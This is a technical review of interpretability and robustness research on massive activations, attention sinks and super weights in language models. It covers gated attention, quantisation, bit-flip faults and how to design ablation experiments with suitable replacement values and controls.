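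However, training can make it very large. Gemma 3 models also normalise both the input and output of each block, yet they have some of the highest activation peaks in any survey. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced these extreme values to the output normalisation. Sandwich normalisation makes massive activations harder to produce but does not rule them out.

The query-key variant keeps the output normalisation but normalises only the queries and keys at the input. This nearly eliminated the spikes, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models produce them mainly to influence queries and keys. Models may instead avoid spikes in this design because a spike would enter the value vectors at full size and be harmful. OLMo-2-7B, the public model without massive activations, uses similar normalisation, so the approach also works outside a short experiment.

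DynamicTanh computes γ·tanh(αx) + β for each channel, with learned α, β and γ. With α = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, a channel value of 2,600 becomes 1 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.197. Unlike under RMSNorm, the large value does not shrink the others, so it cannot hide the token's own content.

Attention sinks survive all three changes because a sink requires only a key distinguishable from the others and a value that does little to distort the head's output. Massive activations provide both, but a vector of ordinary size could too. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as a fixed reference point, although the researchers did not identify how.

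Separating the keys seems to require enough entries in each key. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues shortened each head's keys from 128 entries to 8, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Weakening the feed-forward blocks also raised perplexity, to 12.5 in the model with purely linear blocks and 10.8 in the attention-only model, and both models still had large values.

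The training budget limits how far these results extend. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report 100 billion tokens, far fewer than the original Llama models received, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of two million tokens, which would be only 10 billion. Training length matters, because a standard model trained for twice as long had a largest activation of 1,848, about half that of the shorter run, and a sink ratio of 63.3%. They also judged performance by perplexity alone, a measure that missed GPT-2's drop on HellaSwag.

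*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did find a disadvantage to DynamicTanh in models with two billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The DynamicTanh model failed to train at the standard model's learning rate of 0.0043. It trained successfully only at 0.0005, where its loss was 2.216 (a perplexity of about 9.2), compared with 1.964 (about 7.1) for the standard model.

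The two studies may not disagree. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, low enough for DynamicTanh to train well. The model may lose the ability to learn quickly rather than the ability to predict text. The low rate itself could also explain part of the gap, and training a standard model at 0.0005 would show whether it does.

### Gates that let a head add nothing

A gate gives an attention head a direct way to stay out of the computation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output by numbers that the model computes from the current token:

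y′ = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

Here y is the head's weighted average of values, x is the token's normalised vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever its attention goes, so it no longer needs a harmless token to attend to.

Researchers, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They took the largest activation in each layer and averaged these values across layers.

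| Gate | Average peak activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per entry of each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
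| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

When the gate could not go below 0.5 (last row), it could never switch a head off, and most of the spikes and sinks came back. This suggests that sinks in standard models serve mainly to switch heads off.

In the same row, the restricted gate kept nearly all the spikes and still gave about half of the improvement in perplexity, so losing the spikes is not the only reason gated models predict better. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the improvement to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value matrix and the output matrix are two consecutive linear steps, which together can do no more than a single linear step.

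Extra parameters explain little of the gain. The most detailed gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for additional query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one value per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity much further.

The team then compared gated and standard versions of a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, by far the largest training budget in any of these comparisons. They narrowed the gated model's feed-forward blocks to keep the total size equal. The gated model had a perplexity of 6.130, compared with 6.180 for the standard one, and scored higher on all six benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.2%.

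Gates also made training more stable. In a deeper model trained on one trillion tokens, the standard version failed at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version reached its best perplexity at that rate. DynamicTanh had the opposite effect on stability, so suppressing massive activations does not always make training unstable.

The two models differed most on long texts. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, they scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks. When the researchers then extended the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the standard model scored 31.7 at the new length and the gated one scored 58.8. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but they did not test this explanation directly.

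Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the main effect in their seven-billion-parameter models. With a gate computed from the current token's vector, the largest activation fell to 202 and the sink ratio to 4.5%, with a perplexity of 10.0. With a learned gate that did not depend on the token, the largest activation was 1,922 and the sink ratio was 42.2%. Gates based only on the token's position or its starting vector also left the largest activation above 1,700. A gate evidently has to depend on what the model has already computed about the text in order to replace a sink.

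### Gradient sinks and V-scale

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) argues that massive activations serve their main function during training. To adjust the weights, training works backwards from the last layer, computing a gradient for every internal number, which measures how the loss would change if that number changed slightly.

Suppose that token t gives token j the attention weight aₜⱼ, so the head's output is yₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ. If gₜ is the gradient at yₜ, then the gradient at the value vector of token s is

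Σₜ aₜₛgₜ, summed over all t from s onwards

If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, its value vector receives the sum of half of each of their gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao call this build-up a gradient sink. In their own models and four public ones, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

A long vector weakens this signal before it reaches earlier layers. On the way back through RMSNorm, the gradient's length grows by a factor of at most

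γ_max / rms(h), where rms(h) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here γ_max is the largest learned scaling factor and d is the number of channels. In the earlier spike-token example, rms(h) is about 47 with the two large values and 0.2 without them, so they lower this limit about 235-fold. On this account, training makes the first token's vector long because that protects the rest of the network from an oversized gradient.

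The account predicts that weakening the gradient in some other way should make massive activations unnecessary, even if the sinks remain. To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao introduced V-scale, which shortens each value vector before the head averages them:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C is a learned number for each head. A value vector v keeps 90% of its length if ‖v‖² is nine times C, but only 10% if ‖v‖² is a ninth of C. The gradient through a short vector shrinks too. First tokens usually have short value vectors, so the change affects them most. Heads can still attend to the first token because the change does not directly alter queries or keys.

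In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The token's vector also became much shorter. The sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers.

V-scale also changes what the head outputs, which could itself have shrunk the massive activations. To test this, the researchers trained a control model that used ordinary value vectors in the forward pass, as the standard model does, and applied the V-scale formula only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, which is strong evidence for the gradient account.

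Other results fit this account less well. The gate on value vectors removed most of the spikes but only some of the sinks, which supports the account because the gate also weakens gradients on that path. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues excluded early positions from the training loss, sinks became rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold. If sinks create the pressure that spikes relieve, fewer sinks should mean smaller spikes, though the 64-token measurement may have missed some sinks.

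Suppressing the spikes did little harm to the largest V-scale model, which had one billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the standard model. When several labelled facts competed in a text of 2,048 tokens, it retrieved the right one 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. After the researchers extended the models to longer texts, results were mixed on a harder test with a single hidden fact.

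The results on ordinary benchmarks are less informative. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 56.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 24.9% to 27.1% on a hard science test, but the standard model was close to guessing on both. Accuracy on PIQA fell from 72.5% to 71.5%. Chen, Lin and Yao also measured the length of whole vectors rather than the largest activation, so it is unclear whether any V-scale model falls below the 2024 thresholds.

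### Large values that remain

Several projects have tried to train models without unusually large values, mainly to make them easier to compress, an aim sometimes called outlier-safe pretraining. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, adapted an earlier modified softmax so that it also worked for models that predict the next token. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with learned limits on the inputs to its layers and a penalty on extreme outputs. It was competitive with a standard model even with its weights and activations stored in four bits. That project targeted channels that are large at many tokens, though, not the rare spikes at the first token.

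Removing massive activations can leave behind channels that are large at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found such channels, which closely resemble outlier features, in all four public models they examined, and called them residual sinks. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, channel 1423 is both a residual sink and one of the two channels with massive activations. The two phenomena did not share a channel in the Llama 2 models.

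Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that these channels serve to scale down the others. Suppose every channel of a 4,096-channel vector holds 0.2. RMSNorm turns each of them into 1. If one channel rises to 12.8, its square is as large as the squares of all the others combined, and the others come out at only 0.71. The learned scaling factor for such a channel is often tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. With that factor, the large value comes out at about 0.27, so its main effect is to shrink the other channels.

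Their experiments with two-billion-parameter models tested what happens without this control.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned scaling before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, extra gate after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

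Without gates, training failed when the researchers capped values at 100 or 10. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003 nats. The gates evidently stabilized training in place of the large values.

With gated attention alone, activations still peaked at 2,800, far above the 94 that Qiu, Wang and colleagues reported. Their figure is an average over layers, which explains part of the gap. The rest may come from residual sinks, which attention gates do not replace.

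The last two rows of the table show two ways to replace massive activations. Learned scaling multiplies each channel by a parameter just before normalisation, which moves the large quantity into the parameters and lets a moderate value in the stream have the effect of a large one. The extra gate instead uses a factor that the model computes for each token, and it gave the lowest loss of the six.

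These results also narrow a disagreement about whether large values are necessary. In a talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu describes them as essential mechanisms, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of design choices. The models seem to need some way to rescale their computations and switch attention heads off. The standard design uses large activations for this, and gates do it at least as well.

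Public models now use some of these alternatives. Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a maximum value of 38.5 in its residual stream, apparently after averaging over layers. The model still has a residual sink in channel 1572.

The evidence on OpenAI's gpt-oss models conflicts. Each head has a learned sink term b, which changes the attention weights to

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

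Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that this removed both attention sinks and massive activations from the tokens of the text. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both sinks and massive activations at the first token, and another survey measured a peak activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. Averaging over layers would not hide a value that large if it lasted through much of the network. The groups may have tested different versions of the model or formatted their prompts differently, which can determine whether massive activations appear.

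## Do massive activations make a model fragile in use?

Massive activations make a model harder to run in low-precision number formats, but there is much less evidence that they cause other failures in ordinary use. The ablation results matter in practice only if some ordinary event has a similar effect, since nobody deletes units from a working model. Low-precision arithmetic could distort large values or the numbers around them. A memory fault or a compression method could destroy a critical weight, and an unusual text could change where massive activations form. Researchers have measured the harm from low-precision arithmetic in many models. Deliberately removing a critical weight is catastrophic, but researchers have rarely seen one lost by accident. There is only weak evidence that unusual inputs cause failures.

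### One large value on an 8-bit scale

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. In *SignRot*, Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of LLaMA2-7B that used 4.33 gigabytes instead of 13.84 and was 1.65 times as fast.

An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. A simple method spaces them evenly and sets the spacing, or step, from the largest number in a group:

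Δ = max|x| / 127, q = round(x / Δ)

The computer stores the whole number q and later uses Δq in place of x. If the largest value is 2,600, the step Δ is about 20. A massive activation of −1,500 becomes about −1,494, an error of less than 0.4%. Values on the same scale that are smaller than about 10 in magnitude become zero, including all the values near 0.2.

Yu and colleagues reduced weights and activations to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token. A spike at the first token then rounds only that token's ordinary values to zero, and normalisation has already made those values tiny. If all the tokens in a text shared one scale, the spike could also round the ordinary values of every other token to zero. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

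| Model | 16 bits | Plain 8-bit rounding | Largest activation held out | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 5.13 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | – |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | – |

Plain rounding raised Llama-7B's loss by about 0.03 nats, while removing its super weight raised it by 5.4. To reduce the rounding error, Yu and colleagues replaced the largest activation with the median, rounded everything, and then put the original value back. In the three Llama models, protecting this one value gave 71% to 83% of the improvement that SmoothQuant gave by rescaling every channel. It helped Mistral-7B much less, perhaps because that model's normalisation already shrinks the large value.

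Yu and colleagues treated weights in a similar way. They clipped the outlying weights, rounded everything to 4 bits and restored the super weight at 16 bits. Many methods give each group of 64 or 128 weights its own scale so that an outlier affects the rounding of only that group, but the extra scales take up space. With Yu and colleagues' method, accuracy fell more slowly as the groups grew. Two earlier methods protected super weights without identifying them. AWQ multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, and SqueezeLLM kept 0.05% of the weights at 16 bits, always including the super weights.

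Clipping a massive activation without restoring it is riskier. Chen and colleagues reduced one layer in each of eight models to 8 bits and compared the power of the signal with that of the error. With a scale wide enough for the largest value, the signal was about 10 to 25 times as strong as the error in most models with medium or high peaks. When they clipped the largest 0.1% of values, the error was almost as strong as the signal. Clipping can therefore remove most of a massive activation, which is close to what the zeroing experiments did. But this comparison doesn't measure how much worse the predictions became, because the large values supply most of the signal's power.

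Modestly reducing the values of a model's critical units is usually safe. Qin and colleagues found that two large models still worked when those values were halved.

### Rescaling, rotation and prefixes

Four-bit quantization allows only 16 values, so one outlier does more harm than at higher precision. Rescaling methods such as SmoothQuant divide a channel's activations by a number and multiply the matching weights by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged. Rescaling works better for outlier features than for massive activations, because dividing a channel by 100 to shrink one spike also shrinks the ordinary values at every other token. The matching weights also become 100 times as large and may become outliers themselves.

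Rotation instead spreads a large value over all the channels:

Y = XW = (XR)(R⁻¹W)

Here X contains the activations, W contains the weights, and R is a matrix that preserves the length of every vector. R is often an n × n Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/√n or −1/√n.

In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, Gim and colleagues found a token with an activation of 1,510 in one of the 11,008 neurons that feed the down-projection. After rotation, this value adds either 14.4 or −14.4 to each of the 11,008 entries. The other neurons add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the entries form two narrow clusters, and most of the 16 available values fall in the gap between them. If each cluster extends four standard deviations from its centre, the spacing between available values is about 2.2.

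SignRot flips the signs of some entries so that the large value adds 14.4 to all of them. A scale that covers only this one cluster reduces the step to about 0.3. *SmoothRot* (2025) instead rescales the channels before rotating them, because *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found that rotation alone left a larger error than no treatment in the layers with massive outliers.

The next table compares three rotation methods by the perplexity of the resulting 4-bit models on Wikipedia text. QuaRot uses random rotations, while SpinQuant and DartQuant learn some of theirs.

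| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot | SpinQuant | DartQuant | DartQuant with SignRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 6.08 | 5.97 | 5.94 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 8.16 | 7.85 | 7.49 | 7.40 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.86 | 6.60 | 6.38 | 4.93 | 4.86 |

Most of the models still work well at 4 bits, but LLaMA3-70B loses about 0.5 nats even with the best combination, roughly five times as much as LLaMA2-70B. Massive activations probably explain only part of such losses. Adding SignRot to QuaRot, with the same kind of rounding, lowered LLaMA2-7B's average perplexity over ten runs only from 6.06 to 6.05. It lowered LLaMA3-70B's perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88, but that was a single run.

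Owen and colleagues describe a method that puts a few chosen tokens before every text and processes them without quantisation. Massive activations then form in this prefix rather than in the text, which makes the text's tokens easier to round. This should work best in models like LLaMA2-7B, where very few tokens have massive activations.

### Overflow in Gemma 3

Some massive activations are too large for float16, a standard 16-bit number format. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the format's limit, which they give as 65,536, though the largest number it can hold is 65,504. Values beyond the limit become infinity. The next normalisation step divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number", and this spreads to almost everything computed from it. The same problem produced invalid gradients during fine-tuning.

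Chen and colleagues measured peaks far above the limit in Gemma-3-4B (245,760) and Gemma-3-27B (696,320). Gemma-2-27B also exceeds it, with a peak of 157,696.

The usual solution is bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Near 696,320, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 4,096 apart, so a block that adds 1,000 to a channel with that value leaves it unchanged. Gemma models normally run in this format, so they evidently work despite large absolute errors in their largest activations.

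Overflow is a clear case of fragility, but it does not show that the model depends on the value that overflows. Owen and colleagues had to run Gemma-3-12B in a 32-bit format because its activations did not fit in float16. Yet zeroing the model's massive activations barely changed its perplexity, although later blocks may have restored them.

### Random memory errors

Radiation, voltage noise and ageing hardware can flip bits in memory (*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, 2026). The harm depends largely on which bit flips. In bfloat16, flipping the last bit changes a number by less than 1%, but flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies or divides it by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That second flip would turn a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶.

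*RangeGuard* (2026) reports an experiment that flipped random bits in the weights and activations of two Llama models and an image classifier. At a rate of one flipped bit in ten million, most runs lost almost all their accuracy, and a single flip in the wrong exponent bit could be enough to cause this.

Super weights can account for almost none of this damage. Three super weights occupy 48 bits, so at that rate the chance that a flip hits any of them is about 5 in a million. Nearly all the damage must come from ordinary numbers that a flip turns into new outliers.

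Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip, because one flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped 0.03% of the weight bits in four models stored this way, running 1,000 trials per model. Qwen2.5-7B took about 15.7 million flips per trial, but its perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of trials. The rate was 0.1% or 0.2% in the other three models.

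The researchers traced some of the failures in a smaller model, OPT-125M, to single flips. The affected weights all multiplied the same channel, which reached about 6 while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a weight changes by Δw, the output changes by xΔw, where x is the channel's value, so the same flip changes the output 30 times as much when x is 6 as when it is 0.2. A value of 6 is far below the threshold for massive activations, but they measured it at the input to a feed-forward block, where normalisation has already shrunk large values.

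When Liu and Chen rotated the four larger models before rounding, none of them failed in 1,000 trials. QuaRot's rotation, designed for compression, worked equally well. This is the best evidence that large channels make real hardware faults more dangerous, but it is not conclusive. Rotation also evens out the weights, which makes each 8-bit step smaller and each flip less harmful.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested faults at different points in three models. Layers that reduce the number of channels amplified errors, and layers that expand it dampened them. The super weights are in the down-projection, which is a reducing layer, so they are in a sensitive part of the network. Early blocks often recovered from faults even though they contain most known super weights, presumably because a random fault there almost always misses those weights.

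### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning, which makes a trained model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero, largely preserves performance, according to *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026). *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* cites earlier work that removed 30% to 50% of weights without retraining.

That work removed the smallest weights first, which would spare super weights because they are unusually large. Random pruning would be dangerous because deleting 30% of the weights would remove at least one of three super weights about 66% of the time. Dropping whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model could also be risky if the method does not check for super experts.

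Fine-tuning leaves critical units in the same positions. Qin and colleagues found seven such units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When they zeroed the same seven in Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, perplexity rose from about 4 to more than 20 million in both. In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three units found in the instruction-tuned version raised perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351. Yu and colleagues also found super weights at the same positions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models.

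The peaks can change more in size than in position. Chen and colleagues report that instruction tuning left the largest activation unchanged in Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly through changes in the late layers. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not break this mechanism or remove the model's dependence on it. Oh and colleagues reduced that dependence, but only by zeroing weights during training.

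### Unusual inputs

There is little evidence on unusual inputs. Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements on random subsets of 1,000 texts for four models, and the peaks varied by about 10% at most. But no text was longer than 4,096 tokens, and they list rare inputs and longer texts as limitations. A quantised model with a scale fixed in advance would clip any activation larger than those in the sample texts used to set it, so a rare peak could do harm that ordinary tests miss.

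Two earlier findings show that unusual inputs can disturb massive activations. Some Gemma models lose them when the beginning-of-sequence marker is missing, and long runs of one repeated word activate the neurons that normally respond to the first token. Restoring the activations by hand in a Gemma model would help show whether their loss is why the model predicts worse without the marker.

### A few known places to protect

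A few fixed positions are also easier to protect than thousands of scattered ones, and Yu and colleagues found six or fewer super weights in each model they examined. The positions depend little on the text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts tested. SignRot relies on this stability when it chooses one channel per layer from a single sample and uses it for every later text.

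An operator could keep copies of six 16-bit weights in 12 bytes and regularly compare them with the weights in use. These checks would also help against deliberate tampering with stored weights, which is a more realistic threat to particular weights than random errors.

Protecting super weights works less well in models without a short list of critical units, such as Qwen2.5-32B and several Gemma models. It also leaves billions of ordinary weights unprotected, and in bfloat16, flipping a single exponent bit in one of them can be just as destructive.

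## How can one test whether a model survives the loss of a unit?

The basic test is to run the same texts through a model twice, once intact and once with the unit's value replaced, and compare the predictions. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. The usual software supports it with hooks, which are short functions that run after a chosen layer and can overwrite part of its output. The code is short, and most of the effort goes into choosing the replacement value and the comparisons, because a poor choice of either can reverse the conclusion.

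### Setting up the test

The tester first has to state exactly what the test removes, for example "channel 2533 of the residual stream in LLaMA2-7B, at the first token only, in the output of layer 2", so that someone else can repeat it. Naming only the model and channel is too vague, because removing the channel at every token, or removing the weight that writes to it, would be a different test. After the change, the tester should record the same channel in later layers. If a later block writes the large value again, the model never lost it, and the tester has to repeat the removal at every layer.

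Both runs need the same input format, normally the one used in training, including any beginning-of-sequence token. Testing whether first-token activations carry information also requires a second set of runs in which the first token differs between texts.

Both runs also need the same numerical precision. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so rounding can slightly change a replacement value. Qin and colleagues repeated their removals in three small models at 16, 32 and 64 bits and got almost the same results each time, so rounding did not cause the collapses they saw.

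The last preparation is to record the unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ on texts that the test itself doesn't use, with separate figures for the first token, delimiters and other tokens. About 100 texts are usually enough for a massive activation. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, so the standard error of its mean over 100 texts is 141/√100, or about 14, less than 1% of the mean. Similarly, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that the list of weights with the largest spikes in OLMo-1B stopped changing after about 100 of 1,000 texts.

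### Choosing a replacement value

| Replacement | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the model fail when both the unit's usual level and its variation are gone? | The unit may never be zero in normal use |
| The unit's mean | Does the model need the variation? | An average over the wrong tokens can act like zero |
| Its mean at each token position | Does the model need variation beyond what position explains? | Later layers still receive information about position |
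| Its value in another text (resampling) | Does the value have to come from this text? | It can insert false information, and single draws are noisy |
| The constant that does least harm | How well can the model do with any fixed value? | The constant may suit only the texts used to find it |

A simple approximation shows how the results should differ. Suppose the harm is c times the squared difference between the unit's true value and its replacement. The average harm is then

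zero: c(μ² + σ²)
mean: cσ²
resampling: 2cσ²

Replacing a unit's activation with a value sampled from another input does twice as much harm as replacing it with its mean, because the true value and the replacement both vary. This is an approximation that works at best for small changes. It fails when massive activations are set to zero, because normalisation then changes every other channel too.

Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean should give similar results when μ is small compared with σ. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, setting the five attention heads that mattered most for grade-school mathematics to zero lowered performance by 40.6%, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3%. The model evidently relies on how these heads' output varies. By contrast, setting massive activations to zero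 does more harm than setting them to their means, which does almost none.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the same dependence on the mean across models. The two methods produced almost identical patterns of damage in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where average activations were often further from zero, the correlation between the patterns was only 0.54. However, the study apparently replaced activations with a single average over all units. That would be a poor choice for a massive activation, because its own mean is thousands of times larger than a typical unit's.

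Zero is also a more or less arbitrary replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing makes it a component's neutral state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. It deletes the information about the text that the unit passed to later layers, and only the harm from this deletion measures what the unit contributed. It can also "spoof" those layers by giving them false information or a combination of values that they never received in training.

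Their solution is optimal ablation, which uses the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over texts. No replacement that is independent of the text does less average harm than a*. Resampling, for example, averages over values that each do at least as much harm as a* on average. Any harm beyond that of a* must therefore come from spoofing.

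Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to name the person who received something. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the apparent importance of a typical component came from the value the test inserted. The last two figures imply that resampling did nearly twice as much harm as mean ablation, close to the factor of two in the approximation.

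For a single activation, a tester can find a* by plotting the loss for a range of values and choosing the one with the lowest loss. A whole attention head has too many outputs for that. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate a model's mechanisms, gives a procedure that starts at the mean and adjusts the constants by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on separate texts every 50 steps and stops after 150 steps without improvement. The final comparison should use a third set of texts.

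Weights need different treatment because a weight is the same for every text, so it has no variation to remove. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares replacing weights with zero and replacing them with the average weight of the whole matrix, and finds little difference because that average is tiny. A more informative test for a super weight would be to delete it and add back its average contribution (the weight times its neuron's activation), using a separate average for the first token.

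The choice of replacement value matters even more when a test replaces most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that removing only the components behind a prediction gave results within seven points of one another, whether they were replaced with zeros, means or resampled values. When the test kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros looked best partly because they also deleted the components that worked against the prediction.

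Different replacements can identify the same units as important but give different estimates of how much those units matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on the 0.1% of neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points when the neurons' activations were replaced with values from contrasting inputs, and by 6.2 points when they were replaced with means. Both methods left performance on other tasks almost unharmed. A tester therefore cannot compare effect sizes between studies that used different replacements.

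### Controls

Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing randomly chosen units. In the mathematics experiment, removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%, compared with 40.6% for the selected heads. The difference was much smaller in the study of syntactic agreement. Replacing the 1% of units that responded most to grammar lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three quarters as much, so most of the drop was not specific to the grammar-responsive units.

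Zeroing random units as a control sometimes does as much damage as zeroing the selected ones. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models and looked for units that responded more strongly to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They zeroed the top 5% and measured accuracy as how often the models still preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair. Zeroing units in the hidden state lowered accuracy about as much as zeroing random ones. But accuracy fell by about 3% when they zeroed neurons inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, compared with less than 1% for random neurons.

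Without the random removals, the first result would have looked like evidence that the selected hidden-state units handle grammar. The failure probably occurred because every later block takes the hidden state as input, so zeroing any 5% of it disturbs much of the model's work.

Random units are a weak control for a very active unit, because most of them have small values and removing them changes little. A better control matches the size of the change. For an ordinary neuron, the tester can choose others in the same layer with a similar mean and standard deviation. A massive activation may have no match, but the tester can add a number of the same size to an ordinary channel at the same token. If this does as much damage as removing the massive activation, the model may be sensitive to any large disturbance there.

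The number of random units used as controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a unit is no different from 19 random units, there is a 1 in 20 chance that removing it does more harm than removing any of them. With 99 random units, the chance is 1 in 100. This reasoning fails if the tester picked the unit because removing it did the most harm on the same texts, so the tester needs to select the unit on one set of texts and test it on another.

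A search may miss a critical unit because it ranks the candidates poorly. Ranking weights by size failed to find critical ones in five models, as an earlier section described. Qin and colleagues compared rankings in three models with about 70 billion parameters. Removing the units with the largest gradients did limited damage that soon levelled off, even when they removed 1,000 units. When they used their own noise-based ranking, the models collapsed within three to seven removals. A tester should therefore try several rankings before concluding that a model has no critical unit.

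### Testing what a unit encodes

Ablation is a poor way to find out what information a unit holds. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranked the 768 channels of a multilingual BERT model by how much they revealed about properties such as tense or gender. Setting about 400 channels to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually caused no additional errors. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words or meaningless punctuation rather than the right word in the wrong tense. Removing channels from the bottom of the ranking sometimes worked better than removing them from the top.

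They got clearer results by moving the channels towards the values typical of another category:

h′ = h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z) is the average vector for words in category z, such as masculine, q(z′) is the average for another category, such as feminine, and α sets the step size, which is larger for higher-ranked channels. For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing 50 channels this way altered 49% of the predictions, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. Setting 50 channels to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases, and in none of these did the model produce the right word with the wrong gender.

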